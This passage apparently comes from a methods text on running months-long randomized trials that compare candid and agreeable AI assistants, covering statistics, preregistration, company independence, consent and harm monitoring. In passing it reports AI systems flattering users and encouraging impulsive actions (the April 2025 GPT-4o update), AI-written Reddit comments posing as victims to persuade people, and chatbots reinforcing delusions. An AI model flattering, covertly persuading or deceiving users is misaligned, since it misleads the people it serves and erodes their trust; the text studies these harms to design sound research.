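The zero in the first equation is the *exclusion restriction*, the same assumption as in the Facebook trial, and it may not hold exactly. The calculation counts someone as having heard the arguments only if the assistant clearly took its assigned side, but the assistant also mentioned basic income in less committed ways, which could have influenced people too. If so, 0.07 SD would overestimate the effect of the clear arguments. The calculation also requires monotonicity, which here means that nobody would hear the arguments only if assigned to the unmodified assistant. This assumption is safe because fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant heard the arguments.

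Dividing by 0.51 does not make the evidence stronger, because the standard error grows in the same proportion as the estimate, from 0.018 to 0.035 SD. The confidence interval still reaches down to about zero.

The method works better for a hidden argument about one policy than for a personality that affects every conversation. Researchers might define treatment as discussing at least one quarrel in which the two assistants would take different sides. But a candid assistant's replies on other subjects could also affect a woman who never mentions her family. The exclusion restriction would then fail, and the division would exaggerate the effect of the advice about quarrels.

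Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing everyone who opened the assistant at least once. People cannot react to an assistant's personality before their first conversation, so if both arms receive the same invitation, the personality cannot affect who opens the assistant, and the comparison keeps the benefit of randomization. Kirk and colleagues lost little by leaving out the 32 people who never had a conversation. Leaving out people who quit in the second week could have biased the comparison, because the assistant might have made them quit.

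In their 28-day trial of text and voice versions of ChatGPT, Fang and colleagues excluded participants who missed three daily tasks in a row, averaged fewer than 10 messages a session, answered surveys late or used the wrong mode. They analyzed 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. Someone who felt awkward talking aloud to a chatbot would have been more likely to break these rules in a voice arm than in the text arm, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than the version they used.

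### Why hours of use are not a randomized dose

Comparing heavy users with light ones may mislead researchers about the effects of low use. In the same trial, participants averaged from 1 to nearly 28 minutes of use a day. Those who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier, spent less time with other people and depended on it more, even after Fang and colleagues adjusted for their starting scores.

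But participants chose how long to talk, so this result is a correlation and has the same weakness as surveys that compare heavy and light AI users. For example, a breakup in the second week could make someone lonelier and also lead them to talk to the chatbot more, and adjusting for scores from the start of the trial would not correct for that.

Adjusting for hours of use can also bias the randomized comparison. Suppose half the people in each arm are lonely, scoring 3 on a four-point scale, and half are not, scoring 2. With the text version, lonely people talk for six minutes a day and the others for four. The voice version adds two minutes for everyone but has no effect on loneliness. Among people who talk for six minutes, all the text users are lonely and none of the voice users are, so voice appears to lower loneliness by one point.

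Something similar may have happened in the actual trial. People used the voice versions for 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for text. After adjusting for duration, voice users were 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than text users. People with assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people with free choice, but this finding has the same weakness, because people with free choice talked for longer. Comparing whole arms without adjusting for duration would have avoided this problem.

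To test whether more use has a larger effect, researchers can randomly encourage some participants to use the assistant more, for instance by sending half of each arm a weekly suggestion to discuss a recent disagreement with it. They can also group participants by their behavior before assignment, which the assigned personality cannot have affected. Velez and colleagues did this when they used run-in conversations to predict who would hear the most arguments.

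### When participants keep another chatbot

Few participants will use only the assistant they are assigned. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, about a third of participants used assistants other than ChatGPT more than a few times a week when they joined. Someone assigned a candid assistant may still have ChatGPT on her phone and turn to it when she expects the candid one to give an answer she won't like.

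This makes the arms more alike. In the earlier example of a manipulation check, the agreeable assistant agreed with users who were wrong 90% of the time and the candid one 20%, a difference of 70 percentage points. Suppose an ordinary chatbot does so 70% of the time, and that people in both arms take 40% of their problems to one. The rates of agreement that they encounter are

agreeable arm: 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 70 = 82%,

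candid arm: 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 70 = 40%,

and the difference falls to 42 points. If people with the candid assistant take 60% of their problems elsewhere and people with the agreeable one only 20%, it falls to 36 points.

Which problems the woman brings to her candid assistant matters as well as how many. If she asks it about quarrels in which she feels secure and asks ChatGPT about the rest, the trial's logs will make her look as if she is usually in the right. She might also paste the candid assistant's verdict into ChatGPT, ask whether it was fair, and remember the second opinion.

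Whether this is a flaw depends on who will use the result. A company that makes its own assistant more candid will see the same behavior, because its users can also go to competitors, so the difference between arms with other chatbots available is the right estimate for it. A regulator considering a rule for every company's assistants needs to know the effect when users have no more agreeable chatbot to turn to, and the trial would probably underestimate it.

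Researchers need to measure participants' use of other chatbots, and each method misses some of it. The browser extension of Zhao and colleagues, for example, missed other chatbots on phones. Screen-time records list the apps people opened but not what they discussed. A short weekly question such as "The last time you asked an AI about someone close to you, which one did you use?" can fill part of that gap. People may be reluctant to admit to using other chatbots, so the survey should say that this is allowed and that the answer does not affect payment.

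Missing participants can also distort figures for compliance and outside use. Zhao and colleagues report that 81% of the two-week arm and 92% of the one-day arm fully complied with the assigned break, but only among people who completed the endline. Of everyone randomized, 70% and 68% were confirmed to have complied. Similarly, a figure for outside use based only on people who answer weekly surveys may leave out those who have switched entirely to another chatbot.

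Blocking other chatbots would increase the difference in exposure between the arms, but the trial would then lose people who refuse to give them up, as deactivation experiments do. It is better to let participants use other chatbots and make the assigned assistant good enough that they have little reason to.

Researchers should not drop participants who used another chatbot, because a candid assistant may have led them to do so. They can instead divide the difference in outcomes by the share of the intended contrast that participants encountered. In the first example, that share is 42 / 70 = 0.6, so an observed effect of 0.06 SD would suggest an effect of 0.10 SD if participants had used no other chatbots. This calculation assumes that the effect is proportional to the difference in agreement, and it would be wrong if one frank answer at the right moment has as much effect as ten.

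## Preregistration and independence from AI companies

A six-month trial gives researchers many chances to choose which result to present after they have seen the data. If they measure five outcomes at months 2, 4, 6 and 9, they have 20 comparisons between the candid and agreeable arms before they look at any subgroup. If the two assistants had identical effects and the 20 results were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be

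1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Answers from the same people are correlated, so the real figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. The usual protection is a *pre-analysis plan*. Before they have any data, researchers write down how they will analyze it and deposit the plan with a registry that records the date.

A preregistered plan binds only the people who sign it, so a company whose product hosts the trial can still change the assistant or withhold data. The researchers therefore also need an agreement with the company about who controls the assistant and the data.

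### What to fix in advance

The table shows what a plan for this trial could contain.

| Decision | Example |
|---|---|
| Primary outcomes | Satisfaction with time spent with people named at the start; apologizing when at fault; overconfidence in forecasts; intellectual humility |
| Date | Month 6, with all other dates secondary |
| Main contrast | Everyone assigned the candid assistant minus everyone assigned the agreeable one, adjusted for first answers |
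| Smallest effect of interest | 0.10 SD |
| Several outcomes | Holm correction across the four primary outcomes |
| Dropout | Estimates with and without weights, plus Lee bounds |
| Changing the assistant | Only if the model is withdrawn or fails a preset check, in both arms on the same day |
| Stopping early | Only on a preset rule, applied by people outside the research team |

In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) report that their plan for a trial that paid people to leave the two platforms specified the subgroups and the exact equation, and included empty versions of the main tables. They registered the plan the day before the first accounts were switched off and updated it the day before the endline survey opened. Filling empty tables with made-up data is a good way to find decisions that researchers haven't made yet.

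Preregistration records whether a test looks for effects in one direction or both. Velez and colleagues registered a one-sided test because they expected hidden arguments to move people only toward the side argued. Their main result has a one-sided p-value of 0.025. A two-sided test would have given about 0.05, so whether the effect counts as significant depends on that choice. Candor could improve or damage a relationship, so a trial of personalities needs two-sided tests.

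The stopping rule matters because each look at the results adds another chance of a false positive. Suppose researchers test the main outcome after collecting a third, two-thirds and all of the data, and stop as soon as p is below 0.05. The chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 11%. If they stop early only when p is below 0.001, it stays close to 5%. A vague rule is little help. Facebook (2020) promised, when it announced the 2020 election study, to stop the research if it detected unanticipated effects, but it didn't say how large those effects would have to be.

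### Correcting for four outcomes

The *Holm correction* limits the chance of even one false positive among a set of tests to 5%. Researchers sort the p-values from smallest to largest. They compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on, and stop at the first p-value above its threshold.

| Outcome | p-value | Threshold | Result |
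|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with time together | 0.004 | 0.05 / 4 = 0.0125 | Significant |
| Intellectual humility | 0.015 | 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167 | Significant |
| Overconfidence | 0.030 | 0.05 / 2 = 0.025 | Not significant |
| Apologizing when at fault | 0.040 | 0.05 | Not significant |

The last p-value is below its own threshold, but the procedure had already stopped. Without a correction, all four results would have counted as significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction, which compares every p-value with 0.0125, would have kept only the first.

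Extra primary outcomes therefore require more participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 SD on a given outcome at the strictest threshold, researchers would need to start with about 1,900 people per arm instead of 1,340. For a long list of secondary outcomes, they can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. Allcott and colleagues used this method for all their tests.

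Researchers also have to decide which outcomes to group together when correcting for multiple tests. Zhao and colleagues registered loneliness and emotional state as separate hypotheses and did not correct for testing both. Their p-value for loneliness was 0.028, which a Holm correction across the two would have doubled to 0.056. They followed their plan, but a reader who sees the two outcomes as two chances to find one benefit should consider the result weaker.

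### When no difference is a finding

Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that two assistants have nearly the same effect. A p-value above 0.05 in an ordinary significance test is not enough, because a small trial can easily produce one even when the effects differ. Researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as 0.15 SD. They then run two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one to rule out differences of −0.15 SD or lower and one to rule out differences of 0.15 SD or higher. If both tests succeed, they conclude that any difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.15 and 0.15 SD.

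The humility result of Ibrahim and colleagues shows how it works. With the standard error calculated earlier, the 90% interval for the difference between the agreeable and neutral arms is

0.01 ± 1.645 × 0.077, or about −0.12 to 0.14,

so it would pass with a margin of 0.15 but fail with a margin of 0.10. Anyone who picks the margin after seeing the interval can make the test come out either way, which is why the smallest effect of interest belongs in the plan.

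A trial with 1,005 people completing in each arm would be more likely to rule out small effects. If candor truly had no effect, and first and last answers correlated at 0.6, the trial would have about a 75% chance of ruling out effects of 0.10 SD or more, and a 99% chance of ruling out effects of 0.15 SD or more.

An effect can also be real but too small to matter. The 90% interval for the effect of the hidden political arguments runs from about 0.004 to 0.064 SD, which excludes zero and anything as large as 0.10. This may be the most useful outcome for a developer, because it shows that changing the personality has an effect, but one too small to justify a costly redesign.

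### What three AI trials changed

All three teams departed from their plans and published a list of the changes. A change is most dangerous when researchers make it after seeing results, when it affects one arm more than the other, or when it replaces the original question.

By that standard, Zhao and colleagues' change of main model is the most serious. Averaging over all the surveys, instead of comparing only the first and last, uses more data and is reasonable. But it answers a slightly different question and may have affected whether the loneliness result was significant. If first and last loneliness scores correlate at 0.8, the planned comparison would have had a standard error of about 0.054 SD, and a difference of 0.10 SD would have given a p-value of about 0.06. The similar size of the planned estimate therefore supports their conclusion about how large the effect is more than the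 claim that it is not zero. It would have been better to present the planned estimate first and the new one beside it.

Ibrahim and colleagues dropped *random slopes* from their models of repeated ratings. Random slopes let each person's ratings follow a different trend over time, whereas random intercepts only let each person's average level differ. If people's trends do differ, leaving out the slopes makes a difference in trends between arms look more certain than it is. This problem could most affect the finding that feelings of being understood rose faster with the agreeable assistant. Before-and-after comparisons, such as the one for humility, used a different model and are unaffected. The plan allowed the simpler model if the fuller one failed to converge (the software could not find a stable solution), but the published list of deviations includes no reason for the change.

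They also had not specified how to calculate *d*. For weekly outcomes, they divided by the standard deviation (SD) of people's averages over the whole trial. Averaging reduces week-to-week noise, so this SD is smaller than the SD of single answers, which makes *d* larger. Researchers who state their smallest effect of interest in SD units also have to specify which SD they will use.

Velez and colleagues listed six deviations. The largest was adding the economics story and suggested conversation topics midway through the trial. Every arm received both features, so the comparison stayed fair, but the trial no longer measured what happens when people are left to their own interests. At the earlier pace, it would have taken another 11 weeks for as many people to hear the arguments. The assistant had little effect even with the extra opportunities, so the change strengthens the conclusion that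 hidden persuasion is weak, though it would have been a serious objection if the effect had been large.

Canceling the second endline because the first found a small effect could not bias the first, but it is a bad general rule. If researchers measure persistence only after a large first result, the published evidence on persistence will come disproportionately from trials in which chance inflated that result. This is another reason to run the last survey whatever the earlier ones find, and to set aside the money for it at the start.

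Velez and colleagues also ran one check later than planned. They had promised to confirm, before exporting any outcomes, that people with many predicted openings for the hidden arguments heard at least twice as many of those arguments as others did. They ran the check about 11 hours after the endline opened, when they had already seen preliminary results. They had nothing to gain from the delay, because the check used only conversation logs and the analysis it allowed found no effect.

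The plan also did not define who would count as supporting basic income in an imagined vote, so the figures of 1 and 21 percentage points depend on a later decision to count neutral answers as opposition. These figures illustrate the main results, which use the full scale and do not depend on that decision.

### Review before the results

In a *registered report*, a journal reviews the question, methods and analysis plan before researchers collect data. If the reviewers approve, the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the results, as long as the researchers follow the plan or justify any departures from it. With an ordinary preregistration, the journal can still reject a null result as uninteresting.

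Early review is particularly valuable for a trial that nobody will want to repeat soon. A reviewer who notices that the "candid" assistant contradicts users even when they are right can have it fixed before 2,700 people spend six months with it. A reviewer of the finished paper would find the flaw only after the money had been spent. However, early review can take months, and the provider may retire the model in the meantime, so the journal should approve a procedure for building and testing the assistants rather than one particular version.

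### Independence by permission

The 2020 Facebook and Instagram election study, which included the deactivation trial and the trial of newest-first feeds, was an ambitious attempt to study a technology company's product with the company's help. Facebook (now Meta) paid for the research but not for the outside academics' time. Two academics, Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker, chose the other 15. According to Allcott and colleagues, the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text, and Meta could not block publication. It could review papers to remove confidential or personal information. NORC, a survey organization at the University of Chicago, ran the surveys, and its ethics board approved the study.

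Meta said in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison whom Facebook had invited to observe the project, spent more than 500 hours in meetings and conducted 41 interviews. He told Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that he considered the studies rigorous and trustworthy, but that the partnership, which he called "independence by permission", was a poor model for others.

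One of Wagner's reasons is that the academics never had the raw data on individual users. Outside researchers often get such data by becoming temporary employees of the company, but this group had refused any financial tie to Meta, so they could not get access that way. Instead, they checked code and watched Meta's researchers run analyses on a shared screen. Some academics wanted to invent new versions of the feed, and Meta refused. One team asked for data on who follows whom and understood that Meta had said no. After a journal had accepted the team's paper, a Meta researcher said that Meta could have provided some network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

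Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers recommended finishing the platform experiments first, after telling Wagner they expected those to show the smallest effects. The recommendation had an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyze. But the first headlines suggested that Facebook was not to blame for polarization, and Wagner thought Meta's public statement went beyond what the papers showed.

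Meta's refusal to try new designs may be the most important precedent for a trial of assistants. A company might agree to compare two personalities it already offers but refuse to build a candid assistant that fits the researchers' definition. The trial would then not answer the researchers' question, even if it were independent in every other way.

### The control group that changed

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024), a paper by outside researchers, identified a problem that preregistration had not prevented. During the three-month trial of newest-first feeds, Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to the control condition, its ordinary feed, intended to reduce the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The trial's published paper, by Guess and colleagues, did not report the changes.

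Guess and colleagues had found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ordinary feed than in the newest-first one. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election. Suppose that drop applied to the entire experiment and came only from the emergency changes. Without them, the share in the ordinary feed, relative to the newest-first feed, would have been

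(1 − 0.409) / (1 − 0.24) ≈ 0.78,

or 22% lower instead of 41%. This is only a rough guide. The drop began about 40 days into a 90-day experiment, and the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. On the other hand, a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden part of the feed's effect.

Random assignment still made the two groups comparable, so the experiment correctly compared the newest-first feed with whatever Meta was showing at the time, but it is a mistake to treat that as Meta's usual feed. Guess and colleagues had cautioned that a different ranking system might give different results, but readers could not apply that caution without knowing that the system had changed during the study.

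The argument has since widened to who controls the data. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two academics from the project, agree that companies have too much power over access, but reject other researchers' charge that such studies let industry partners control how variables were coded. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* counters that findings are hard to replicate when academics rely on a platform's own classifiers, and that none of the original papers explicitly mentioned the emergency measures. The academics' control over the text does not answer this last point, because people can report only the changes they know about and recognize as important.

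Suppose a trial compares an agreeable assistant with a candid one. In month 4, after bad publicity about flattery, the company quietly reduces how often the agreeable assistant agrees with mistaken users from 90% to 50%. If the candid assistant still agrees with them 20% of the time, the difference between the arms falls from 70 to 30 percentage points for the rest of the trial. Researchers who did not know about the change would conclude that the effect of candor fades.

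### What a short company test missed

Companies already run randomized experiments, called A/B tests, that give a new version of their assistant to a small share of users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such a test failed. On April 24 and 25, 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update on April 28.

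Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations had looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

A larger A/B test would not have helped, because it would only have measured users' approval more precisely. The test recorded ratings of replies, preferences between versions and patterns of use, and people tend to like being agreed with. The update's training had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional signal, so the test partly favored behavior that training had reinforced. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use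 changes over time.

A months-long trial could add what the A/B test lacked, such as reports from users' relatives. Companies would still need quick checks, because they cannot wait six months before every release. OpenAI has since added sycophancy to its pre-release checks, and a long trial could show which results on such checks predict later harm.

OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, so researchers running a six-month trial could expect two or three. OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle.

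### Terms for a months-long trial

If researchers run the trial inside a company, the contract should require the company to keep the assistants fixed or, failing that, to give the researchers a dated record of every change that could affect participants, including emergency safety measures. The company should also keep participants out of its other experiments. Researchers need their own way to check for changes, for example by sending the same test messages to both assistants every day from accounts the company cannot identify. A sudden rise in agreement would then show up within days, even if no one had reported a change.

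The researchers should define candor and approve both assistants before the trial begins. An outside organization should assign participants to arms and hold the survey answers, as NORC did for the surveys in 2020. The company would put consenting participants' conversation records in a secure system where the researchers can analyze the original data, not just totals. Neither the company nor the researchers would then have exclusive access to the whole dataset.

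Publication needs equally definite rules. The company could have 30 days to identify private information in a paper, but no right to delay it for any other reason. The plan should fix the order of the main papers, and company executives should not see results before the public does. If the company ends the trial early, it should have to publish its reason and hand over the data collected so far. Money from several sources, paid through an independent body, would weaken any threat by the company to end the trial.

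Contracts and laws may not be enough to make platforms share data. Casas, Dagher and O'Loughlin (2025), in *How do we get platforms to share data with independent researchers?*, argue that platforms have strong incentives to comply only partly, or not at all, even with rules everyone has agreed on. They recommend strong oversight and public pressure as well as regulation.

Researchers who study assistants can build their own, an advantage over those who study social media. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* points out that academics can produce their own data in most industries, whereas social media companies have exclusive access to theirs. Researchers can't recreate Facebook with everyone's friends on it, but Velez and colleagues built a working assistant and recruited thousands of people to use it. A smaller trial on an independent platform, with the same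 outcomes and definition of candor, could run alongside the company's. If the results differed, the setting might be the reason, but the company would have to explain the difference in public.

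## The ethics of altering or withholding an assistant

University researchers need approval from an ethics committee, called an institutional review board in the US, before they enroll anyone. A six-month trial gives the committee more to consider than a single conversation does. Participants will make decisions about marriages and jobs with help from an assistant whose judgment the researchers have altered, and some will miss the assistant when the trial ends.

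### What participants need to know

For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the feeds of 689,003 users without telling them. It hid posts with positive words from some users, posts with negative words from others, and randomly chosen posts from control groups. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* that people who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own (*d* = 0.02). The paper counted users' agreement to Facebook's data policy, which is required to open an account, as informed consent. Cornell University, where two of the three researchers were based, did not review the experiment because Facebook had run it for internal purposes.

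After readers questioned this, the journal's editor, Verma, noted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook, as a private company, had no duty to follow the US federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of getting informed consent and letting people opt out.

The tiny average effect does not answer the objection, because it does not show how a week of gloomier posts affected users who were already depressed. Nobody could warn those users or check on them afterward, because they did not know they were in an experiment.

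In the second case, researchers at the University of Zurich spent several months posting AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite arguments against their own views. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The researchers said they had checked every comment for harm, and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They admitted breaking the forum's rule against AI comments and apologized.

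Ho (2025) reported that a university committee had reviewed the experiment beforehand, as one of four studies in a project on reducing polarization. The committee called it "exceptionally challenging", according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. It recommended that the researchers justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. The recommendations were not legally binding, and Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not heeded them.

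The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the insights were important and the risks minimal. The university told Research Live that the researchers then decided "of their own accord" not to publish (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*), so the deception did not produce the publication that was supposed to justify it. The forum's moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first.

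The trial of hidden political arguments shows that researchers can disclose a good deal and still run the comparison. Velez and colleagues' consent form warned participants that they might be exposed to persuasive information, but did not name the subject. The review boards at Yale and Columbia classed the study as exempt, a category for low-risk research. People in the persuasive arm were only 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the platform was trying to persuade them, so the warning evidently did not expose the hidden instruction to most of them. The warning may also have made participants more resistant to the arguments, but the size of any such effect is unknown because the study had no unwarned group.

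A consent form for a trial of personalities could tell everyone the following:

- You will receive one of several versions of an AI assistant, which differ in how readily they agree with you.
- Your version may support a bad plan or criticize a good one, so check important decisions with someone you trust.
- The researchers will explain the exact differences, and what they expected to find, only when the trial is over.

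Under the third item, people agree in advance to receive incomplete information, which ethicists call *authorized deception*. The first two disclose more than an advertisement for the trial would need to. They could make participants more cautious, and the advice to consult someone could itself lead to more conversations with friends. Both arms receive the same form, so the comparison stays fair, though the effect may be smaller. The experiment on warning labels suggests the reduction would be modest, since telling people an assistant might flatter them had no detectable effect on its influence.

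Participants must also keep consenting throughout the study. A woman who joins in January may be separating from her husband by April, and she might not want an experimental assistant advising her on it. Researchers should remind participants every month or two that they can stop using the assistant and still be paid for surveys.

### May researchers assign an assistant that flatters?

In medicine, the usual condition for assigning treatments at random is *equipoise*, real uncertainty about which treatment is better. The philosopher Benjamin Freedman argued in 1987 that the uncertainty has to exist among experts as a group, so a doctor who favors one treatment can still enroll patients if well-informed colleagues disagree with her.

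The evidence does not settle whether candor is better for users, though many people who study sycophancy probably expect it to be. Three weeks with an agreeable assistant did not detectably lower humility, and the finding that it lowered satisfaction with social life was exploratory. Participants found the assistant closest to a candid one less respectful than an ordinary assistant. Months of correction might discourage some people or drive them to a worse source of advice. No trial has compared candid and agreeable assistants for that long.

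Whether equipoise exists also depends on how agreeable the assistant is. Experts can reasonably disagree about whether using an assistant as supportive as today's products for six months is harmful, but hardly any would defend one that praises a diabetic's plan to stop taking insulin.

Agreeable assistants are already in wide use, which is a further argument for the trial. People who decline to take part will probably keep using one, so an agreeable arm that resembles ordinary products exposes participants to little that they would not encounter anyway. The results could also help far more users than the trial enrolls.

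Critics can reply that researchers are responsible for what they assign. No committee would let a researcher assign people to smoke, even though shops sell cigarettes. A trial can also increase exposure to a risk. Ibrahim and colleagues, for example, paid people to have 12 conversations about questionable plans, including unhealthy ways of coping. The participants consented, and Stanford's review board approved the study. But the assistants differ most on the topics where bad advice does the most damage.

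Commercial assistants may improve during a trial while researchers keep theirs fixed to preserve the comparison. OpenAI, for example, began withdrawing its most flattering update within days of releasing it. If commercial assistants become franker in month 3, people in the agreeable arm will have a worse assistant than they would have had outside the trial. Someone independent should compare that arm's assistant with current products partway through.

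The critics' reply is persuasive if the assistant flatters users more than any existing product does, but much weaker if it flatters them about as much as existing products do. Researchers should therefore make the agreeable assistant no more agreeable than products on the market, and prevent both assistants from ever endorsing things such as violence or quitting prescribed medication.

This limit makes the trial more expensive. In the invented figures used earlier, the agreeable assistant agreed with mistaken users 90% of the time, an ordinary chatbot 70% and the candid assistant 20%. Lowering the agreeable assistant to 70% shrinks the gap from 70 to 50 percentage points. If the effect is proportional to the gap, the number of people needed rises by a factor of

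(70 / 50)² ≈ 2,

from 1,340 to about 2,630 per arm.

### Objections to experiments as such

Some people will object to the trial even if they would accept either assistant. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer et al., 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one scenario, a hospital director who wants doctors to follow precautions against infection could print them on the doctors' badges or on posters. Participants generally approved of either policy for all patients, but they approved less when the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. People with relevant professional training reacted in much the same way.

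Robert Mislavsky, Berkeley Dietvorst and Uri Simonsohn offered a different explanation. Suppose people judge an experiment by the policy they like less, and they disagree about which policy that is. This table uses invented ratings on a five-point scale.

| | Badges for all | Posters for all | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the participants | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| The other half | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Average | 4 | 4 | 3 |

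Nobody here rates the experiment lower than the policy they like less, but the experiment's average rating is lower than either policy's. Mislavsky and colleagues found that people disliked corporate experiments no more than they disliked the worst condition in each.

Meyer's group responded in 2020 by asking the same people to rate both policies and the experiment. Many rated the experiment below the policy they liked less, which averaging cannot explain. But in 2023 Nina Mazar and colleagues tested other scenarios and concluded that this aversion to experiments did not appear to generalize. Some people evidently object to experiments as such, but it is unclear how many.

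Researchers can find out whether people object to one of the assistants or to the experiment by asking a sample of likely users how acceptable it would be to give everyone the agreeable assistant, give everyone the candid one, or assign the two at random. If most people object to the agreeable assistant, the researchers should make it less agreeable. If people accept both assistants but object to the experiment, it may help to explain more clearly why nobody knows which assistant is better.

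Meyer's findings also point to a double standard. OpenAI did not need anyone's consent to release its flattering update to ChatGPT's users in April 2025, but researchers would need every volunteer's consent to study the same behavior. This is a reason to examine untested product changes more closely. Consent is still just as important in a trial, because volunteers agree to let researchers collect details of their private lives, as well as to use the assistant.

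### Taking an assistant away

Withholding AI can deprive people of something they depend on. In the two-week trial by Zhao and colleagues, giving up AI had no detectable effect on time spent working. However, the p-value of 0.576 implies a confidence interval from about −0.20 to 0.11 SD, so a moderate fall is possible. Time spent working also does not measure how much people got done, since a student without AI might study just as long for an exam and cover less. Zhao and colleagues consider complete abstention unlikely to be practical or desirable. A six-month ban would be far harder to defend than a two-week one.

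Some people would lose help they depend on. A blind user may rely on an assistant to describe photographs, and someone with dyslexia may use it to check every letter to the bank. Others use assistants for company. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, 33% of participants had turned to AI for company, conversation or comfort in the previous year, and 4% did so daily.

Payment makes such a loss voluntary, but it can also pressure people to accept it. Ethicists call an offer an *undue inducement* when it is so attractive that people accept risks they would otherwise refuse, or hide a reason they should not take part. The $80 bonus in the two-week trial is much harder to turn down for someone behind on the rent than for someone with a good salary.

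The payment conditions matter as well as the amount. Participants received the $80 if they complied, so someone who badly needed an AI's help on day 13 would have risked the whole bonus by using one. Paying by the day would have put only $5.71 at risk. Researchers could also allow exceptions for accessibility tools and emergencies without reducing pay.

A trial that replaces one assistant with another avoids most of these harms if the replacement does what the old one did. The platform that Velez and colleagues built, for instance, could read replies aloud and take spoken questions, which some disabled people need. Paying participants for surveys instead of use limits bias from dropout and also protects them, because nobody has to keep talking to an upsetting assistant to earn a bonus.

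### Watching for harm

In the worst reported harms of agreeable AI, chatbots reinforced the delusions or suicidal thoughts of people in crisis. Researchers should screen out volunteers with recent suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, and those who face violence at home. An agreeable assistant might tell a violent husband that his anger is justified, and a candid one might tell his wife to apologize to him if she has told it only part of her story.

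Screening should not go much further. If researchers excluded everyone who is lonely or has ever been depressed, the study would leave out many of the people who turn to an assistant for support, and a company might wrongly take the results as evidence that its product is safe for everyone.

Screening also misses people whose troubles begin later. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a trial of 2,680 people would include about four such people in a given week, or somewhat fewer after screening.

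Nobody can read every conversation in time to help them. Participants in the trial by Velez and colleagues had 202,521 conversations in about eight weeks. The researchers used software that sent instant alerts about unsafe exchanges, so that staff could respond. Most alerts from such a system will be false. Suppose 2,680 people have ten conversations each in a week, of which ten involve a crisis. If the software catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in 200 of the others, it will send

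9 + 26,790 / 200 ≈ 143 alerts,

about 20 a day, of which only 6% are real. The trial therefore needs trained people to review alerts at night and on weekends, not just a researcher who checks a screen in the morning.

When a user is in distress, the assistant has to respond before anyone else can. In the social media pilot by Velez and colleagues, the assistant that praised social media was instructed to stop if the user was in distress and to direct the user to appropriate help. Agreeable and candid assistants should do the same, with identical crisis replies in both arms. If a steering vector sets the personality, the software should switch it off when the user is in distress. A steered personality persists when users ask for a different tone, so steering might also weaken a written safety instruction.

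An independent monitoring board, which medical trials call a data and safety monitoring board, should track serious events in each arm while the researchers do not see the totals. These events should include emergencies and decisions that are hard to undo, such as leaving a partner, quitting a job or stopping medication. A breakup is not always harmful, so the board would need to read the relevant conversations.

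The board must act on weaker evidence of harm than researchers would need to stop the trial early for a benefit. Suppose ten participants have a psychiatric emergency, eight of them in the agreeable arm. If the assistants were equally safe, a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time, so the difference is not statistically significant. A sensible board might still pause enrollment and read the transcripts. The stopping rules should list which events trigger a pause and which end the trial, and a single death that the assistant may have encouraged should be enough to trigger a pause.

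Gradual harms are harder to write a rule for, because a fall in closeness to family is one of the effects the trial is meant to detect. The board could ignore small differences and step in only if the agreeable arm does worse by, say, 0.3 SD or more at month 2 or 4.

### From four weeks to six months

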